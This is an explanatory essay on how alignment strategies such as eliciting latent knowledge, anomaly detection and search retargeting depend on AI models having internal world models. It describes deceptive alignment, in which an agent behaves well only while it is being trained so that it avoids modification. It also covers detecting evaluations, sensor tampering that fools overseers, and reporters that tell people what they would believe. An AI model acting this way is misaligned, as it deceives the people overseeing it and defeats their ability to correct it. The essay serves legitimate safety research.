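# Which AI Alignment Strategies Depend on Models Having World Models

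## What a world model is and how a strategy can depend on one

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including in untested situations. Many alignment proposals assume that a trained system contains a world model, which is roughly an internal representation of whatever produces the data it receives, such as the board behind a list of chess moves or the room behind a camera image. If a system has one, people might read facts from it that the system does not report, correct the model, or tie the system's goals to something in it. If the system instead gets its answers from, say, a very large set of narrow rules, it may have no such representation to use in these ways. Proposals that evaluate only a system's outputs can often be used whether or not the system has a world model.

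The term "world model" is loosely defined. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes three definitions from the AI literature. One covers any internal representation that simulates some aspect of the outside world; another adds that the representation must preserve as much causal structure as the agent's tasks require. Mitchell also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which sorts models by the questions they can help someone answer. For the solar system, a look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions but can't show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravity. Two people who disagree about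 whether an AI system "has a world model" may have different points on this scale in mind.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, usually arranged in layers. Training adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the outputs are good; nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether a network represents the position of a chess piece, researchers have to search the activations, because none of the numbers are labeled "position". White-box methods examine a network's activations or weights, while black-box methods examine only its inputs and outputs.

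Researchers usually look for a world model with a probe, a small classifier separate from the network. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations, label each input with the true fact, and train the probe to predict that fact from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is decodable.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why a probe's success is weaker evidence than it sounds. A powerful enough probe can learn the answers itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this by giving words random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and comparing its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the real labels. The gap tended to be large for linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, and small for more elaborate ones, which is why many researchers prefer linear probes. But researchers train a probe separately, after the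 network has been trained, so even a perfect linear probe is only evidence about what the activations contain. It doesn't show whether the network's later layers use that content.

To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change its activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a case in which a probe and this kind of intervention gave different results. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy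 on those versions. The network relied instead on a single link from a closing bracket back to its opening partner. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link.

Even here, it may be wrong to call the information about depth and distance "unused", because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that it helps set up the crucial link. An intervention tests only the route it cuts and may miss another. The evidence is also limited to two-layer networks on a task that can be solved by finding one matching token.

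### The definition, by way of a vacuum cleaner

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition of a world model for this purpose. Its running example is a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by a neural network.

The world, $W$, is a real living room with the robot somewhere in it. A camera is the observation function $\alpha$, and its images of the room are the input data $X$. The network computes a function $f$ from images to motor commands, $Y$. If we cut the network somewhere in the middle, the first part, $f_1$, maps an image to a set of activations $Z$, and the second part, $f_2$, maps those activations to motor commands.

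The candidate world model, $M$, is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. There are two ways to arrive at it. A person can look at the room and mark the plan; call that function $\varphi_1$. Or one can photograph the room, run the network halfway, and apply a probe $g$ to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both ways give the same result:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

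In practice the match doesn't have to be exact, and how close it must be is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a partial world model with heuristics, which are narrow rules that give right answers in some situations without representing the whole state. Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, seems to combine the two.

So far the definition is trivial, because any function $g$ satisfies the equation if we define $M$ as the result of applying $g$ to the activations. To prevent this, we must choose both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. For $g$, these are usually linear functions. Because $\varphi_1$ takes the messy real world as its input, it may only have to be something a person can understand, in which case human labellers determine its outputs instead of a mathematical formula.

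Researchers sometimes argue that a network carries out a certain algorithm because interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm, given some mapping between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and had learned nothing. Swapping activations between inputs changed the models' output just as an algorithm for a grammatical task predicted, every time. So adding interventions doesn't fix the problem with a probe of unlimited complexity. But restricting the mapping to linear functions can miss concepts, since there is good evidence that networks encode some of them nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know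 of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. Any finding that a network has or lacks a world model therefore depends on what the researcher counts as simple.

Another feature of the definition that matters for alignment is that it concerns the network's internals rather than its performance. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions by looking up move sequences in a stored table never makes a mistake, but by this definition it has no model of the game.

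### Learned, emergent, causal, local

A network can meet the definition for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions.

The world model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could have read it off the raw input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social relations, so finding such a picture inside a language model does not show that the model learned it in this sense. A theorem by Floris Takens provides another example. Suppose a system has $n$ dimensions, and an observer records a single number from it at each moment. Under mild conditions, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings contains a smoothly deformed copy of the system's full state. A network that learns to predict the next reading might therefore appear to have discovered the hidden system, even though its input already contained that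 copy.

It must also be emergent: no simple function should recover it from the output. If the vacuum cleaner's task were to print its own coordinates, coordinates among its activations would surprise nobody. (The word has another use in AI, for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which Li and colleagues set aside.)

The causal condition is that the world model affects the network's output, which researchers can test by changing the world model and observing the output. A world model is causally complete if it alone fixes the output, meaning that $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$ for some function $\varphi_2$. In the vacuum cleaner's case, the marked floor plan would be enough to work out every motor command. It may be possible to find complete world models in networks that do artificial tasks such as modular addition, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT.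 Their weaker version requires only that the world model fix some aspect of the output. For example, in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Because the neuron fixes the sentiment of the text, it is a causal world model of the reviewer's opinion, even though it does not determine the next character.

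Finally, a world model may be local, valid in some situations and not in others. Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave language models short descriptions of events and trained probes to recover the resulting situation, for example whether a chest is empty or holds a key. The probes found such information, but the study did not show that the same representation had any role when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues speculate that this kind of contextual model is the most anyone can hope for in general-purpose systems. If they are right, an alignment method that relies on a world model needs testing in the situations where people will use the method, because success elsewhere is weak evidence that it will work there.

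### States and actions

The definition by Li and colleagues deliberately covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A floor plan with a dot marking a robot's position, for example, doesn't show where the robot would be after a left turn. This is a real limit because planning consists largely of comparing what different actions would lead to.

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the term "world model" has long covered the effects of an agent's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, split an agent into a large network that learns how its environment behaves and a small controller that learns to act using that network. The survey *World Models* (2026) still defines the term by how an environment evolves and how the agent's actions affect it. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI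 Laboratory, 2026), the environment has a hidden state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent receives only partial observations, so it must estimate the current state as well as model the transitions.

Engineers use "world model" to mean a separate network that predicts an environment well. In Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, the designers put that network there and know which part it is. Li and colleagues use the term for a simple, readable representation of the environment's state in a network's activations, and they point out that a network can predict well without having one. In a language model, researchers have to find out whether such a representation formed during training, and where. A world model in the weaker sense represents only the state, while one in the stronger sense also represents how the state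 changes. A method for reading facts can work with the weaker kind, but a method that redirects an agent's planning generally needs the stronger kind.

### What a strategy can require

Alignment strategies vary widely in how much of a world model they need. Suppose a family wants its vacuum cleaner to stay out of the nursery. The family's options range from ones that require nothing of the network's internals to ones that require a great deal.

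1. No internal representation. The family watches where the machine goes during training and penalises every visit to the nursery. How the network arrives at its motor commands makes no difference to the method.
2. Decodable information. A probe on the activations sounds an alarm whenever it reads "nursery". The network need not use that information itself.
3. Information that the network uses. The family overwrites the internal position so that the machine turns round at the door. This fails if the motor commands depend on something else.
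4. A coherent world model, one that treats inputs leading to the same state alike and inputs leading to different states differently. Without coherence, an edit that works when the machine arrives from the hall may do nothing when it arrives from the kitchen.
5. Concepts that match human ones. The network's ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, might contain carpeted and bare areas but no nursery. If the nursery is the only carpeted room, nobody will notice until someone carpets the study.
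6. A goal defined over those concepts. The network chooses movements by how well they serve a target, and the target refers to things like "nursery", so that someone could change the target and leave everything else alone.

The most common confusion is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can decode from its activations, and this problem is not confined to toy networks. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model from Google, while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into 16,384 features. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending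 on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The flips did not make the model honest, since in one test 86 of 90 went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts. The probe could perhaps still serve as an alarm, as long as the correlation behind it holds in deployment, but editing the model through the features most aligned with the probe would mostly change the probe's readout.

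Whether a network uses information also depends on the task. On the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's account, a network represents something only if it uses the information about it, and representations are attributed relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this account loses generality, because it doesn't justify saying that a network represents a thing in general. For alignment, that loss seems acceptable, because a strategy has to work in particular situations, and evidence that a network uses information in one situation does not automatically transfer to others.

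Coherence is separate from accuracy. Quanta Magazine described a model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets. The items on the list also don't form a strict sequence in which each requires the one before it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain activations in the middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A network can therefore use information that a given probe cannot recover. Describing a model as having beliefs involves several items at once, since a belief has to track the truth, fit with the model's other representations and guide what the model does.

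### Three ways to depend on a world model

How much a strategy requires is one thing, and what happens when the requirement fails is another.

Some strategies fail completely if the AI has no world model. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding an AI's internal concept of what people want and rewiring its internal search process to pursue it. This is impossible if the AI lacks either the concept or the search process.

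Other strategies work better with a readable world model but don't need one. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who can decide on the arguments alone but would benefit from any evidence of what a debater's activations represent. Rohin Shah wrote in a reply to Wentworth's post that methods like debate become less effective gradually as interpretability tools get worse, whereas retargeting a search gets no benefit from weak tools.

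In the remaining kind of dependence, the danger that a strategy guards against arises only if the model has a world model. The standard example is deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal behaves well during training because it represents that training would otherwise change it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with an agent that lives on a grid for five rounds. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is corner B, and they can modify it only after each of the first two rounds. If it heads for B immediately, they correct it, and it reaches B in only one of the five rounds. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent can form the second plan only if it represents the training schedule, the training objective and the consequences of its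 own choices, which together make up a world model in the stronger sense, one that includes the agent itself.

Researchers disagree about how far present systems meet that condition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the most capable models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. However, the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, partly because models may recognise public tests only from having memorised them. Telling tests from real use would also fall short of what Hubinger and colleagues require, since a classifier could do it without representing that anyone is selecting it for anything.

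One strategy can depend on a world model in more than one of these ways. A probe for deception fails if the model lacks the relevant representation, but then deception is also unlikely. Wentworth similarly says that if his assumptions are false, the system may not be very dangerous. This reassurance applies only if the representation is really absent. A model could represent its own training, act on that representation, and encode it in a form that linear probes miss. The probe would then fail even though the danger is present.

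## Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may act on information it does not report, which alignment researchers call latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report this information truthfully, even when nobody can check the answers. They wanted a method that would work however training had shaped the model's internals, but they didn't find one. They did explain in detail how the obvious methods can fail, which showed how much any such method assumes about a model's internals.

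### The vault and the diamond

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators. The owners don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

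The owners judge a plan by what the camera would show, so they don't have to understand the plan itself. But some plans would lose the diamond and still look good on camera. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. Nothing in the search rules out such plans, because their predicted videos show what the owners want to see.

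Christiano and colleagues say that in these cases the predictor "knows" about the tampering, meaning that it could not otherwise have predicted the video so well. In one variant, the robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the robbery. A predictor that forecasts the rip must have taken the screen into account in its computation, even though it outputs only a video.

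Christiano and colleagues think the owners should install more cameras. But sufficiently clever plans might defeat any number of cameras, and it seems bad to have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from your own security system. The researchers would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answers were honest, the owners could reject every plan that ends in tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

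### Two reporters with the same score

The designers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They train it on situations that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers honestly in these situations will also do so in situations that nobody can judge.

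To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose workings are easy to describe. It uses a Bayes net, a set of variables (or nodes) joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Some nodes stand for the actions and the video. Others stand for things the camera doesn't record directly, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, then computes probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. The people in the example also think with a Bayes net, but theirs has different nodes.

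The desired reporter is the direct translator, which uses a function for each human node to compute that node's value from the predictor's nodes. Suppose people think of the diamond as being inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and reports which human category its location falls under.

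The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It ignores nearly everything that the predictor has worked out and takes only the actions and the predicted video. From these it computes what a person who saw them would believe. Write $z$ for the values of the predictor's nodes, $a$ for the actions, $v$ for the video, $T$ for the translation and $H$ for human judgement. The two reporters then answer as follows:

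$$R_{\text{translator}} = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}} = H(a, v)$$

The training labels come from people who look at actions and videos, so every label is a value of $H(a,v)$. Wherever these people are right, $T(z) = H(a,v)$ and both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters disagree only where a person would be wrong, and the training data deliberately excludes those situations. Any that are included by mistake favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes while the direct translator loses points for correct answers. So the data cannot favour the direct translator, and which reporter emerges depends on what kinds of solution the training process tends to find. If it finds the human simulator, asking the reporter questions achieves nothing, because the search will again favour any tampering that would fool a person.

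Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks only a few of the others answers wrongly and is penalized, but a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred answers correctly. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but the same problem then recurs at a higher level, because training a network may be an easier way to discover some regularities than any science that people can follow.

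### Penalties on the wrong reporter

The other approach is to keep the labels and penalise some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a possible world where it fails. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little indication of how often it would fail in practice.

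A builder might start by penalising complexity, but if the predictor is large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. The penalty seems promising because the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. However, the size of that model depends only on people, and the, translator can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for example, the translator may have to identify atoms, then molecules, then rigid bodies before it can count the people in a room.

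Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The breaker replies that the inferences needed on the training examples may not be very hard. In that case the human simulator needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, and the translator eventually needs more than that as the predictor grows. Adding extremely hard inferences, such as the content of an encrypted message, may not help, since both reporters could fail on them equally. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some cleverly designed dataset would give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

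A third penalty is based on the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor must work out what happens in the vault before what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspect. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads. In the ripped-screen example, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator also needs the later computation that determines whether the video will ever reveal it.

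The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is clear what people will believe, but not yet whether the robber will steal the diamond. Suppose a reporter outputs "the diamond is safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. This reporter can stop earlier than the honest one, so training with the penalty favors it if the shortcut ever saves time on the training examples.

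Christiano and colleagues didn't see these failures as a reason to despair. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture.

### What the proposal assumes

Christiano and colleagues count a trained model as failing if it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list features that together would make it hard to deny that the model knew better. These features show what the proposal needs.

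The model has to contain the information, meaning that some feature of its computation must correlate robustly with the fact in question, such as where the diamond is. This is close to requiring that the information be decodable, though it need not be decodable by a simple linear probe.

The information also has to shape the model's predictions. The correlation must be part of why the model predicts well, and on the given input the model must predict better than it would have if the other answer had been true. A fact that can be decoded from the model but that the model doesn't use would not count as knowledge the model has but doesn't report.

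Finally, the model's concepts have to map onto human ones. This is the least secure of the assumptions, and Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify the mapping precisely or even say why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both predict well because their models each correspond to reality in some way. A translator would use the first correspondence to get from the predictor's model to the world, and the second to get from the world to the human's model. They also require the model to understand how people use words, since otherwise a wrong answer might only reflect a misunderstanding, but unfortunately a model that understands people that well is also well equipped to simulate them.

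The mapping doesn't have to cover the parts of an AI's model that people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, meaning questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer. For example, an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no chairs in its ontology. If you ask it whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago, it should still say yes, provided the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, it looks the same because that person chose a good match, and saying that nothing happened would be plainly wrong. The mapping has to preserve this difference between an ordinary history and a contrived one.

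Christiano and colleagues use the Bayes net as a test case because a model could work that way and the case is easy to reason about. They do not assume that real models work this way, and expect them to be messy, with heuristics, different methods for different situations, and algorithms that nobody has thought of. A method meant to work for every model must also work for one that uses a Bayes net, and they doubt that honesty would be easier to train in a messier model.

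### Mismatched concepts and scattered heuristics

Finding the right translation would probably be manageable if the predictor's nodes were the human ones plus some extra detail. It is harder if the predictor lacks the human nodes. To show how this could happen, Christiano and colleagues imagine that people seek better labels by adopting whatever change to their own Bayes net gives the best predictions, then label the training examples using the improved net. The best net might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could then predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

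*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term ontology identification for the problem of finding the correspondence between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The standard illustration is a machine that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but the paper considers this sort of mismatch unlikely and relatively easy to deal with. An AI might also forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what an individual person wants. The paper's greatest concern is a mismatch that is hard to describe, in which the model's working parts don't resemble anything people would call a concept. It is uncertain how common this would be, and says ontology identification might be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of the remaining difficulty. The concern would be smaller if different learners tend to arrive at much the same concepts, as the natural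 abstraction hypothesis holds.

The predictor may also have no single internal state to translate, only a large stock of heuristics. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility but add only that messiness may change how large a model has to be before the problems appear. The consequences depend on what the heuristics keep track of.

A predictor might rely on the heuristic that the next image from a vault camera nearly always resembles the last. This heuristic gives the right video whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief replaces it with a good fake, and it works the same way in both cases. The predictor would therefore not know about the theft in the sense defined above, and a reporter that called the diamond safe would pass the test even though the diamond was gone. Eliciting latent knowledge thus protects people only against dangers that the model itself represents. However,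 such a predictor would be poor at forecasting the results of elaborate plans, so it would be a poor tool for finding clever ways to deceive anyone.

It would be more troublesome if the heuristics did track tampering, but with a separate heuristic for each kind, such as screens in front of the lens, altered video files and fake diamonds. The direct translator would need a separate part for each heuristic, so it would become more complicated with every one added. The human simulator would not, so a penalty on complexity would start to favor it over the honest reporter sooner. People can also label only obvious tampering, so the reporter could learn to interpret only the heuristics that obvious tampering triggers. If another heuristic is active only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the reporter would have no labels from which to learn what that heuristic's activity means.

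A coherent world model would help honesty carry over from easy questions to hard ones. If every kind of tampering changed the same internal variable for what is on the pedestal, a reporter that had learned to read that variable in easy cases could keep reading it in hard ones. The formal criteria require only knowledge about the situation at hand, but the hope that honesty will carry over relies on the stronger assumption that the model uses the same variable across situations.

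### Explaining behaviour instead of translating it

The Alignment Research Center's next idea, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in late 2022, avoided translation. It starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts a steady image of a diamond in these situations. When a new plan also leads to a predicted image of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation holds.

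Suppose the usual explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video leaves the image unchanged, but the explanation fails, because the atoms did not stay put. It fails even if the replacement is a perfect copy, atom for atom. More generally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the diamond appears safe. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

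$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on the trusted data, and how much from new ones.

This method doesn't require anyone to find the predictor's concept of a diamond, and it could in principle apply equally to a crude predictor with "diamond" as a built-in object and to one that simulates physics. People convey what they mean by a safe diamond through their choice of trusted examples. But the model still has to use different mechanisms for real and fake diamonds. A predictor that runs on the rule about successive images would defeat the method, because it uses the same rule to produce the picture whether the diamond is real or fake. A patchwork of heuristics would cause false alarms, because a harmless situation that triggered a rarely used rule would look like an anomaly.

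This remains a hope. In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works mainly on a more basic task, predicting a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights rather than running it on samples and assuming that the rest of its behaviour is similar.

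Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, explains why this might matter for safety. Suppose that a model's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds once in a million cases. The catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-18}$, and it would take about $10^{18}$ random samples to measure that directly. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in all. ARC conjectures that for any network $M$ there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets an algorithm $G$ estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does. In a first version of the conjecture, $G$ may take as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and its error must satisfy

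$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}[M].$$

In this version, the "explanation" could simply state the answer. ARC prevents this by asking for good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The explanations are written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and people may find them as incomprehensible as the network itself. This step therefore requires neither human concepts nor a world model. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that are much better than sampling for wide networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any world. It also describes training frontier models with such methods as a long way off.

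The vault problem returns, however, when someone has to define a catastrophe. In ARC's scheme a separate detector judges the model's outputs, and a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. *Competing with sampling* mostly sets this difficulty aside. Winer lists the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good among the technical problems ARC still has to address. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the agenda as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent.

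### Training with a description of the evaluator

Some researchers are trying methods that need no theory of explanation and can be applied to current models. In evaluation-conditioned training, introduced by Harris, Corra and colleagues in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), each training example describes in plain language the evaluator that produced the feedback, including its flaws. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. Harris and colleagues connect this directly to the two reporters. They hope that a model that learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator will draw on its latent knowledge when the prompt describes an ideal one.

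The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on politically slanted writing labeled from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. It then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automated grader rated 64.8 percent of the model's paired answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop.

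The second experiment is closer to the vault example. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether the answer is right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depends on how suggestible the evaluator is, which a label gives as a percentage. When trained with labels between 33 and 100 percent and tested with a label of 0 percent, the model endorsed 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent without labels. The 21.6 percent average includes three training runs, out of nine, that failed to overcome the model's existing tendency to agree.

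These results are weak evidence about the hard case. The model earned a higher reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it whenever the label was below about 67 percent, which was true of half the training examples. It had therefore practiced honesty directly many times, and the test only required it to continue a trend. The experimenters also knew every answer, whereas in the vault nobody can supply even a few correct labels for the kind of tampering that matters most.

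Harris and colleagues raise a further difficulty that arises from the model's own world model. A model might use the label as a clue to which real evaluator is grading it, and then answer to suit that evaluator. A description of a perfect evaluator would match no evaluator the model had encountered, so it might discount the description and keep answering to suit the imperfect ones. Harris and colleagues expect models to take such labels at face value to some extent, because a label only needs to resolve something the model was unsure of about the evaluator, but they say they are uncertain about this.

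## Reading and changing goals inside a model

A model that honestly reports what it knows may still be working toward the wrong goal, so some researchers would like to find the goal inside the model and replace it. The simplest version is Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which would point a model's search for plans at one of the model's own concepts, such as its concept of what the user intends.

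A car's navigation system has a map, a route-finder, and a destination that refers to a place on the map, so the driver can change the destination without changing anything else. A trained network allows the same operation only if it has counterparts of all three: a world model containing the concept people want the network to pursue, a search process that works for many goals, and a goal stored as a reference to something in the world model. If the goal is instead spread over thousands of separate rules, there is no single reference to change.

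If these assumptions hold, retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system will pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth would not trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He also expects that researchers would have to build the target from the model's concepts instead of finding it already there. They would probably have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that the model never became capable with the wrong goal.

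### Is there a search to retarget?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah doubted the assumption about search. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It has to use heuristics to find a few good candidates, and if those heuristics favour the old goal, a new criterion for choosing among the candidates may change very little.

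Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. Another commenter countered that if someone retargeted the chess program Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its table of solved endgames would be useless, because the table records how to win.

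Shah and Wentworth were imagining different designs. Wentworth had in mind a planner that the model calls repeatedly for different subproblems. People seem to have one. His example was a man whose job had included building a prototype office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. A planner that can do all this must accept new goals, and retargeting the model would mean replacing only the outermost one. Shah agreed that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a minor part.

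### Needing only the world model

Thane Ruthenis tries to avoid the assumption about search in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Ruthenis argues that being able to read and edit an AI's world model perfectly would be enough to align it, even if its plans, values and habits stayed opaque. People could find the concept they wanted in the world model and train the AI to pursue it. Or they could discard everything except the world model, including the old goals, and then train a new decision-maker on top of it or even write a search algorithm for it by hand.

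Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part of an AI to read because so many other parts have to use it. An AI that argues with its opponent during a chess game can use the argument to predict their moves, and may even start a quarrel to distract them. To plan across subjects like this, it needs to be able to reach any fact from any other, which favours storing facts in one consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could then read the whole world model without decoding each concept separately.

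This replaces a doubtful assumption about search with a very strong one about the world model, and Ruthenis acknowledges that current models don't seem to meet it. A language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will discuss the tower as if it stood there, but won't mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis thinks this is partly because researchers haven't yet found the unified world model and partly because one forms only in more capable systems. That may be right, but it means today's evidence gives the proposal little support.

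One commenter objected that concepts alone don't determine how an agent acts, since two agents with the same concepts and different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed, noting that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to maximise paperclips. The plan uses the concepts to specify a goal that people choose, so it doesn't assume that an AI with human concepts would have human goals. This reply works for versions of the plan in which people build a new agent. If they keep the old one, they still need a way to make it care about the concept they have found, and reading the world model doesn't give them one.

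### Will the model have the right concepts?

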